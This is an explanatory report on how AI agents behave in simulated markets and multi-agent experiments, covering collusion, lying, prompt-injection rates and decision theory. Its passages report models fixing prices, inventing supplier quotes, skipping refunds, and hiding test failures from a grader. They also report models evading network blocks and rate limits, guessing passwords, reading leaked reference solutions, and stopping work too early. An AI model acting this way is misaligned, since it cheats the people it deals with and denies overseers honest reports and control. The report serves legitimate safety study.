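| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

In June, Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, even after allowing for this difference.

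The July agreements didn't last. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the whole round, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Agents could complain to the simulated management, but TechRepublic notes that every complaint got the same automatic reply and led to no action. Nobody enforced the deals either, so the agents, like Fearon's gunslingers, couldn't rely on each other's promises.

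In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time.

### How much can so few games show?

Some of the differences are too large to put down to luck, even with only fifteen games. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally inclined to collude, there would be about a 1 in 200 chance that all six of Opus 5's games and none of Opus 5.5's four involved a cartel. A larger problem than the small sample is that the two models faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor itself, while Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. The thirty rejected opportunities suggest that Opus 5.5 really is less willing to collude, but only a rerun with the same rivals would show by how much.

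The evidence that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8 is weaker. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The Arena therefore gives some evidence about the effect of the choice of model, but little about any other single property, because all the models in these rounds could send messages and had the same goal.

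### Lying to suppliers

All three models in the September round deceived suppliers, but none colluded with a rival. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This excludes ordinary memory errors.

Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, asked for $1.00 and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for Coke, when the real price was $2.55. It also recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and it was the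 first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 told these lies to get a better price. The two Opus examples come from runs without a rival, so agents can deceive in this way even when they aren't competing with each other. A successful lie mostly moves money from the supplier to the agent, so it isn't conflict in the strict sense. But if suppliers learn that buyers invent quotes, they have no reason to believe a real one, and deals that would benefit both sides may fail.

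It isn't clear that dishonest agents earn more money. In February, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by falsely claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier, according to Claude World. Inc. reported that it then asked for a larger discount, citing made-up quotes from other distributors. But GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, has the highest single-player score, at $15,515. Over six Arena games in July, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

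Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's single-player score, but TechRepublic and Vending Times both present it as the model's average when competing against other agents. This makes the model's behaviour in competition look more profitable than it was.

Opus 4.8 earned less than the more deceptive Opus 4.7, but honesty was probably not the main reason. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its vending machine nearly empty. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's long reasoning also filled up its context, so the software had to condense its history more often and the model remembered less.

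### When sellers stop fighting

A price war is bad for sellers and good for buyers. Suppose three machines sell the same drink, which costs $1 wholesale. Each day 90 customers come by, all willing to pay up to $2, and they buy from the cheapest machine. If all three charge $2, each sells 30 drinks and makes a $30 profit. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it sells all 90 and makes $81. The others then cut their prices too, and if this continues until the price reaches $1, none of them makes a profit.

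For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the price war counts as conflict because all three would be better off charging $2. It no longer counts as conflict once the customers are included, because they save the $90 a day that the sellers lose, and nobody can gain without someone else losing. In a real market, some customers would pay $1.50 but not $2. A cartel that charges $2 loses those sales, which would have benefited both buyer and seller, so cooperation between the sellers can be more wasteful than a price war.

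Collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows. Suppose that one price cut ends the cartel and everyone's profits for good. With three sellers, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the daily discount factor is at least 0.63. With eight sellers, each makes only $11.25 a day from the cartel but could still make $81 once by undercutting, so the threshold rises to about 0.86.

The agents were judged on their balance after a year, so they should have valued a dollar earned tomorrow almost as much as one earned today. Impatience therefore doesn't easily explain why they broke so many truces. They may have expected their rivals to forgive them, or they may not have thought beyond the next few sales.

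The September scores are consistent with competition costing the sellers money. The three models averaged $34,200 playing alone and $26,554 in the Arena, 22% less. Lower prices may explain part of the drop, but the three machines also had to share one location's customers.

### Prices without private messages

Anthropic tested whether agents need to talk to collude. It put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, a standard model in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Each agent paid the same wholesale price, 10, and had to maximise its own profit.

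When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate how the sellers would divide the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board listing everyone's prices, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because competing sellers with identical costs should also charge the same price, close to 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but reports only that the prices matched. It doesn't report how far above 10 they stayed, which would be better evidence.

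If Anthropic is right, banning private messages would not be enough to prevent agents from colluding. A regulator could search emails for an explicit agreement, but agents that follow public prices leave no such record. Hiding the prices would make collusion harder, but buyers need them to find the cheapest seller. The experiment isolates the effect of private messages fairly well, but it doesn't separate the effect of the public board from that of the agents' similarity. Anthropic argues that agents with the same model, instructions and software tend to make the same choices, which would help them settle on a common price without discussing it.

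### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's Project Deal used real belongings, whereas an agent's mistakes in the Arena cost nobody real money. Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. In the market whose deals Anthropic honoured, the agents completed 186 trades worth a little over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model sold items for more and bought them for less, by roughly $2 to $3 each way, when the average trade was worth about $22. People with the weaker agent generally didn't notice they were getting worse deals.

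This gap mostly affects who gets the larger share, but it could cause conflict between owners once they find out about it. It also gives people a reason to pay for a stronger agent even if the total value of the trades stays the same.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference to prices in Project Deal, but telling agents how patient to be had a large effect in Liang and Xu's negotiations. An instruction about patience changes what an agent will accept, whereas an instruction to bargain aggressively may change only its tone.

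In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, assistant agents shopped for customers among many sellers, and other agents represented the sellers, such as restaurants. The best models could find nearly optimal deals under ideal search conditions, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. A restaurant selling to such agents would do well to spend money on a faster agent instead of better food. If every restaurant did this, the extra spending would give none of them an advantage.

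### Do the models know it is a simulation?

A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat them worse than it would treat real ones. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes an expert who says that models now understand their situation well, including training and testing. The reasoning that Andon Labs published supports this view. For example, Fable 5 decided that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

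A model that recognises it is in a simulation can also behave better, because it may expect a penalty. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". In another case, it noticed that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour and considered whether collusion might get it reported, but decided that the simulation allowed price coordination and went ahead. Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse out of fear of the consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics and integrity.

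The Arena could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often these models would collude in a real market. A model that behaves badly there because nobody gets hurt might be more careful with real customers, while one that behaves well to avoid a penalty might be less careful in a real business where it expects nobody to check. In July, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because it saw no clear penalty. A model could easily reach the same conclusion in a real company with poor oversight.

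Some behaviour is hard to explain by simulation awareness alone. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement under the name "market stabilization", which would give it "plausible deniability". An agent that believed nothing in the simulation mattered would not need an excuse. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easy an action is to detect than on how much harm it would do.

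If that is right, telling models that the simulation is real would not be enough. A better test would separately vary whether the model has evidence that real people will bear the costs and whether it expects anyone to examine its actions. An expert told Sky News in February that companies' final rounds of training make finished models much harder to push into such scheming, but the three models that deceived suppliers in September were finished models, already available to paying customers.

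Andon Labs has also started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which AI agents invent their own businesses, sell to real customers and compete to make the most profit. So far, one service, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503. These businesses sell such different things that their agents have little reason to fix prices or start a price war.

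## Which kinds of training make agents aggressive, and which make them easy to exploit?

Training an agent to deal with hostile rivals may also teach it to lie and collude, but leaving that training out may make the agent easier to cheat. The closest thing to an experiment on this is a change Anthropic made between two Claude models. The company trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, then found that this training had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

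### What changed in Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that, in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the model didn't repeat Opus 4.7's misbehaviour but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals with other agents. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a "membership" from a fraudulent supplier.

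Opus 4.8 also did worse in several tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it will read, such as an email or a web page. A rival agent could do this as easily as a person. The injection results below are for models that could reason before acting but didn't have Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending business: final balance at maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
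| Vending business: final balance at high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| General tool use: an injection works within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding: an injection works on one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen: an injection works on one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Web browsing: an injection works on one attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.8 did better in the web browsing test, but the attackers had developed those injections against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on other models. In coding, attackers given 200 attempts did about equally well against both models, succeeding at least once in 60% of scenarios with Opus 4.7 and 57.5% with Opus 4.8.

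Anthropic blames the missing training for the scams and the poor deals, but not for the injections. Opus 4.8 also mistook harmless text for an attack less often, and Anthropic considers this a better balance overall. Some of the extra vulnerability may therefore come from the model becoming more trusting of what it reads in general.

### Did the price agreements stop?

Accounts differ on how much the misbehaviour declined. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that the lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds "disappeared" once Anthropic had removed the training. The system card reports more cautiously that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in other recent models.

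In its own post, Andon Labs wrote that it found no lying or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but that price agreements became rarer and did not stop. The system card's statement may still be accurate, because it refers to the single-player version of the test, where an agent has no rivals to fix prices with.

### Why two models are not a controlled test

Anthropic removed two parts of the training, lessons in business and practice against adversarial agents. The lessons may have taught Opus 4.7 to care too much about profit, or the practice may have taught it the adversarial agents' tricks. Because Anthropic removed both, comparing the two models can't show which part made Opus 4.7 dishonest, or whether the same part also protected it from scams.

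Opus 4.8 also differed from its predecessor in other ways. For example, it was much more honest about its own programming work, and in one test it was about a tenth as likely to be overconfident.

*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* attributes the model's honesty at least partly to the missing training, but the system card makes that link only for the vending business. Anthropic may also have changed other training that affected honesty.

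At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 ended with 73% less money than Opus 4.7, but it also used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. At high effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned about as much as Opus 4.7 did at maximum effort, and comparing those two settings reduces the gap to 47%. This is probably a better estimate of the effect of the change in training, though still a rough one.

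The removed training is also unlikely to be the original source of the misbehaviour, because Opus 4.6 had already recruited its rivals into a cartel in February. Anderson writes that Claude began to lie and form cartels when Anthropic introduced training against adversarial agents, but the system card describes that training as part of Opus 4.7. Either Opus 4.6 had similar training, or something else can produce the same behaviour.

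An agent's instructions may also make it aggressive. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's work, the prompt for an Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview threatened to shut down underperforming agents. If an agent lies after such a threat, the prompt may be as much the cause as its training.

A controlled test would make four versions of one partly trained model: one with the business training, one with the practice against adversarial agents, one with both and one with neither. All four would face the same rivals, with the same prompt and a similar amount of reasoning.

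### Do agents have to choose between being cheated and cheating?

Results from later models suggest that they don't. Claude Fable 5, released in June, went back to lying to suppliers and starting cartels, but Andon Labs found that it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. It also finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, even though GPT-5.5 accepted no price agreements. In April, GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That description comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has an interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs reported the June result itself.

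Opus 5 resists prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that single injections succeeded 0.56% of the time in coding, 0.54% in operating a computer and 3.7% in web browsing. Opus 5 also had the best overall scores so far in Anthropic's automated audit of misbehaviour, in which a second model puts it in difficult situations and a third grades what it does. At least by these measures, a model can become harder to attack and better behaved at the same time.

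Yet Opus 5 broke more truces than any other agent in the July Arena. The audit may have missed this behavior because it covers few situations with several agents. Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft of the assessment at Anthropic's request, recommended acknowledging this limitation, and Anthropic plans to add such situations. Breaking truces didn't win Opus 5 the round. According to TechFeed, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

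An agent can do much to protect itself from being cheated without dishonest tactics such as inventing a rival offer. It can check a supplier's record, refuse a high price or buy elsewhere. Opus 4.8 may have lost these skills along with the dishonest ones because Anthropic removed the training that taught both. The company says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

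### A source that lies and a colleague who is right

An agent also has to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this in August with two experiments, one in which the agent should believe a lone voice and one in which it should not.

In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out when a false report contradicted an honest one. Anthropic compared the agent's choices with those produced by two simple rules. One was to trust every scout, and the other was to ignore the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it.

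Newer models generally did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

In the second experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have decided the vote for the better one. Each model did this task 400 times. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could weigh the evidence once they had it. The scores don't show whether the groups that chose wrongly never mentioned the decisive fact or heard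 it and ignored it.

Making agents more suspicious in general would lead them to believe the liar less often, but also the colleague who is right. Suppose each of three agents receives 100 reports that contradict what everyone else says. A trusting agent believes 90% of the true reports and 60% of the false ones, while a suspicious agent believes 50% and 10%. A third agent, which is better at telling true reports from false ones, believes 90% and 10%. The table counts the true reports each agent rejects and the false ones it believes.

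| Agent | Mistakes if 10 reports are false | Mistakes if 60 reports are false |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 15 | 40 |
| Suspicious | 46 | 26 |
| Better at telling them apart | 10 | 10 |

How suspicious an agent should be depends on how common lies are. An agent that trained among cheats may be too suspicious of honest colleagues, and one that trained only with reliable helpers may be too trusting in a market. This could explain part of the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, though nobody has tested the two models on these tasks.

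Anthropic argues that human trust works because it depends on the situation. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and the risk of a bad reputation deters lying. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. In the two experiments, however, an agent could check whether a report contradicts what others have observed, as the lying scout's does, or adds something nobody else has seen, as the lone colleague's does. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so it seems to have become better at judging reports, not just more or less trusting.

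### Three ways to reward a group

Anderson discusses training agents in groups by rewarding them for the group's success, rewarding them for their contribution relative to others, or making them compete. To see how much the choice matters, suppose one of three agents can give up 2 points of its own score to either raise or lower another agent's score by 10. The table shows how each action changes the first agent's reward.

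| What training rewards | Helping | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The group's total score | +8 | −12 |
| The agent's own score | −2 | −2 |
| Its own score minus the average of the other two | −7 | +3 |

**Fully cooperative training** encourages helping, but it can make agents too obliging. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards did very well together and badly against selfish partners. According to Anderson, the only training of this kind that developers have made public teaches a model to work as a subagent. OpenAI believes such training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another when a group of them attacked another company's systems. OpenAI's explanation covers one incident and doesn't compare models with and without the training.

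Anderson predicts that strong deference will make large-scale collusion more likely, and suggests that limits on tokens and turns may push agents towards terse messages that people can't understand. Both claims are plausible, but Anderson presents no experiment that tests them. Anderson would be less worried if deference came mainly from subagent training than if agents had learned to collude as a general way of getting results, presumably because developers could then change the training.

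**Relative-performance training** can make sabotage worthwhile even when the agent gains nothing directly from it, as the last row of the table shows. Anderson is mostly concerned with a subtler version, where a grader estimates how much each agent contributed to a shared task. An agent could then gain by doing little, claiming credit for others' work, or disguising its own work so that others can't build on it. For example, agents doing research in a shared code repository might deliberately make their changes hard to follow, though all of this is a forecast.

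**Competitive training** rewards an agent for its own score where it can gain from others' losses. If the saboteur gets half of the 10 points its rival loses, as when customers move to the next vending machine, sabotage again earns it a net 3 points. The main evidence, Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.7, has the weaknesses described above. Anderson forecasts that more of this training would produce more extreme behaviour. Agents that learn to resist manipulation by others might also resist changes to their current goal and become harder for people to correct.

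Adding a grader, a second model that lowers the reward when it detects bad behaviour, may not help. Anderson argues that if misbehaviour still increases their reward, agents will learn to hide it from the grader. Something similar has happened outside training, with a grader the model had not been trained against. The grader read only the latest 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's record and sent the model back to work whenever it found failing tests. Opus 4.8 concluded that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed" and planned to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

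### Finishing the task at any cost

An agent can become aggressive without competing with anyone, because another agent's work may interfere with its task. Developers reward models for completing tasks, which can teach a model to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around.

When Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8 inside the company, it found that the model tried to get past a network block in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. In other cases, the model kept retrying after a "too many requests" error, although its instructions said not to. It reasoned that stopping would waste good results, or that retrying served "the overriding GOAL stated at top". Limits on requests often protect a shared service, so an agent that ignores them can harm other users without intending to.

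Later models have behaved in similar ways. An early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that it represents these actions as transgressive even as it takes them, so teaching it which actions are wrong may not be enough. Anthropic again found that when Mythos 5.1 broke rules, which was rare, it was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. That model was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to. An owner could presumably have it lie to other agents.

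Anthropic measures overeagerness more directly by giving models tasks that they can't complete as intended. For example, it might ask a model to label an issue in a code repository when no such issue exists. The model should report the problem, but an overeager one creates the issue and labels it. Opus 4.8 was overeager less often than any earlier Claude model, whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged such behaviour. Discouraging it reduced the rate further, so instructions can restrain some of the overeagerness that remains after training.

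Restraint also has drawbacks. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped too early, asked unnecessary questions and sometimes told them to go to bed. A developer who responds by rewarding persistence risks bringing back the overeager behaviour, unless the training also rewards the model for recognising when it should stop.

These observations don't prove that rewarding completion causes the behaviour, because Anthropic didn't compare otherwise identical models trained with different rewards. But its review of several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.8's training shows how rewards could teach it. The model sometimes recovered the reference solution from leftover files, or chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would check. When such an attempt earns full reward, training makes similar attempts more likely.

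The same persistence may have prolonged the fights over the shared server, where Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating, citing their instructions as justification. Anthropic reports no results for Opus 4.7, so we can't tell from the experiment whether removing the business and adversarial training helped Opus 4.8 settle sooner than those two models.

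## What changes when the agents are copies of one model?

All copies of a model share the habits it learned in training, so they tend to act alike in similar situations. This can make them all fail at once, but it might also give them a reason to cooperate that unrelated agents lack.

### Thirty agents and one name

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, all running on the same model. Each could create a branch, a separate line of changes to the shared code, and 18 of the 30 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with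 similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Acting alike can also leave agents worse off. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

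The queue is a social dilemma. Asking more often helps an agent if the others ask rarely, but if they all ask often, hardly anyone gets a job through. Agents running on different models would have had the same incentive, and Anthropic doesn't report a run with mixed models, so we can't tell how much of the flood of requests happened because the agents were copies of one model. A mixed group might have included some agents that asked less often.

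Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, even if being copies doesn't make any single one more likely to err. Suppose 30 agents each have a 10% chance of making a certain mistake, so that three make it on average. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half make it is below one in a hundred million, and the other agents can often correct it. If all 30 always act alike, there is a 10% chance that every one makes it. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this danger, because it gives the same 10% in both cases. A majority vote doesn't help either, because the copies all vote the same way.

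Anderson worries about a more serious version, in which something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, makes every agent that reads it misbehave. A monitor running on the same model might fail the same way, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on conventions. Even identical agents could spread out their requests if each waited a random time before retrying.

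### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

If two agents always make the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither can get 5 points while the other gets 0. They either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome given that it chooses that action. Let *q* be the probability that the copy makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which is true when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

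According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. The agent's move doesn't change its copy's move, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting earns more against either move, so a causal reasoner always defects, even against a perfect copy. Two causal reasoners get 1 point each, while two evidential reasoners who are confident that their moves will match get 3 each.

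A record of past agreement isn't enough to establish *q*. Two programs that always defect match every time, but their record is no evidence that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. An evidential reasoner needs evidence that the two would match whichever move it made.

The dispute grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an agent gets one box and may also take a second, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has put a large sum in the first box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second. Suppose the sums are $1,000 and $1 million and the predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential reasoner takes only the first box, because it expects $900,000 from doing so and $101,000 from taking both. A causal reasoner takes both, because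 the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A copy that runs the same function on the same input will produce the same output, so the agent and its copy should both cooperate.

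*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) defends causal decision theory. It argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that causal decision theory then also recommends taking one box. It treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a different kind of problem, where defecting is correct. The two problems seem less distinct for AI copies, because running the same weights on the same text is very close to simulating the other player.

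### How training can choose a decision theory

An agent may follow one of these decision theories even if its developer never thought about them. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied an agent that picks the action that will get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer is a simple model of the reward in reinforcement learning, and its score is an estimate of how good the outcome will be. The decision theory the agent follows depends on what the overseer looks at before giving the score.

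Suppose the overseer scores the agent only on the points it has when the game is over. The agent's choice then depends on how it predicts those points. Against a copy that is likely to make the same choice, an agent that uses evidential decision theory cooperates, while one that uses causal decision theory defects.

Suppose the overseer sees only the agent's move and must estimate the points from it. An evidential overseer calculates E[*U* | *a*], the expected value of the outcome given the action *a*. If the copy matches 90% of the time, cooperation scores 2.7 and defection scores 1.4. A causal overseer calculates E[*U* | do(*a*)], where do(*a*) means that somebody sets the action from outside, so it is no longer evidence about the copy. If this overseer assigns equal probability to the copy cooperating and defecting, cooperation scores 1.5 and defection scores 3. The agent's own decision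 theory no longer matters, because its move causes its score, which even a causal agent takes into account. It will cooperate under the evidential overseer and defect under the causal one.

Oesterheld's proof covers correlations that arise from ordinary causes. It doesn't cover the purely logical link between two runs of the same program, though Oesterheld expects the result to hold there too. The theorem also assumes an agent that already has a model of the world and maximises its score exactly, which is a simplification for a language model. But developers do score agents both on actual outcomes, by running tests, and on a grader's guess about the consequences of a proposed action.

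Oesterheld left open which decision theory ordinary reinforcement learning leads to. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own reward learned to defect even though they were playing against copies of themselves. One likely reason is that the two copies had the same probability of defecting but drew their moves independently. A copy that defected in a given game was no more likely to face a defector, so defecting earned more points and training reinforced it.

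Training can also change the views a model expresses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports how Kimi K2.6's answers to 130 questions changed after reinforcement learning in environments resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. The model switched from the evidential view to the causal one on 24 questions and the other way on 2. That split is too uneven to attribute to chance, but the result covers one model and concerns its stated views rather than its actions.

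### Which theory do language models prefer?

Those questions come from DTBench, a test of reasoning about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as which option a given decision theory recommends, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

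Leading models mostly reject causal decision theory when asked. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to the main models of early 2026 and found that they take one box. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials each, according to the post about Kimi. In its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. The company now includes a decision theory evaluation in its assessments, for example in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

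Some of the questions measure attitude poorly. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more like a causal reasoner, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but someone can think a warning unnecessary without accepting causal decision theory. Models' training data also includes many arguments about Newcomb's problem, so their answers may not predict what they do in a game.

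### Do models cooperate with agents like themselves?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Without this information, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
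| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply to 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises to 100% over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Each rate comes from only ten answers, but the difference between always cooperating and never cooperating is clear enough. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100%.

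The models' written reasoning suggests that most of their cooperation was selfish, because they usually cited their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, they increasingly argued that similar players would reach the same decision.

A similarity score is ambiguous, and the best move depends on how the agent interprets it. Some models took 80% to mean that the other player would make the same move with probability 0.8. Most often they assumed that it would otherwise defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of their own move. With the usual payoffs, the opposite-move reading makes cooperating the better choice only if the probability of a match, *q*, is above 5/7. If a player that doesn't match always defects, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. At a score of 50%, one evidential reasoner could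 therefore cooperate while another defects.

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for similar players, in which no player expects to gain by changing its strategy if the other would make the same change with probability *b*. At *b* = 0, this is the ordinary equilibrium, and at *b* = 1, copies have to choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Game, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once *b* is above 1/2. Yet the models had much more difficulty cooperating in the Public Goods Game, where there was more than one other player. They also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities, so they weren't simply doing this calculation.

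### Similarity that means nothing

Many of the models also acted on similarity scores they should have ignored. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. The choice of test made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified agreement on coin tosses or die rolls as uninformative about the other player, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%.

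The researchers then measured how similar five models really were and told them the results before they played each other. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. "Calculated" scores usually measure how often two models gave the same answers. For "judged" scores, each model estimated the similarity after reading the other's answers and reasoning.

| Source of the score | Calculated | Judged by the models |
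|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Very hard exam questions | 2% | 62% |

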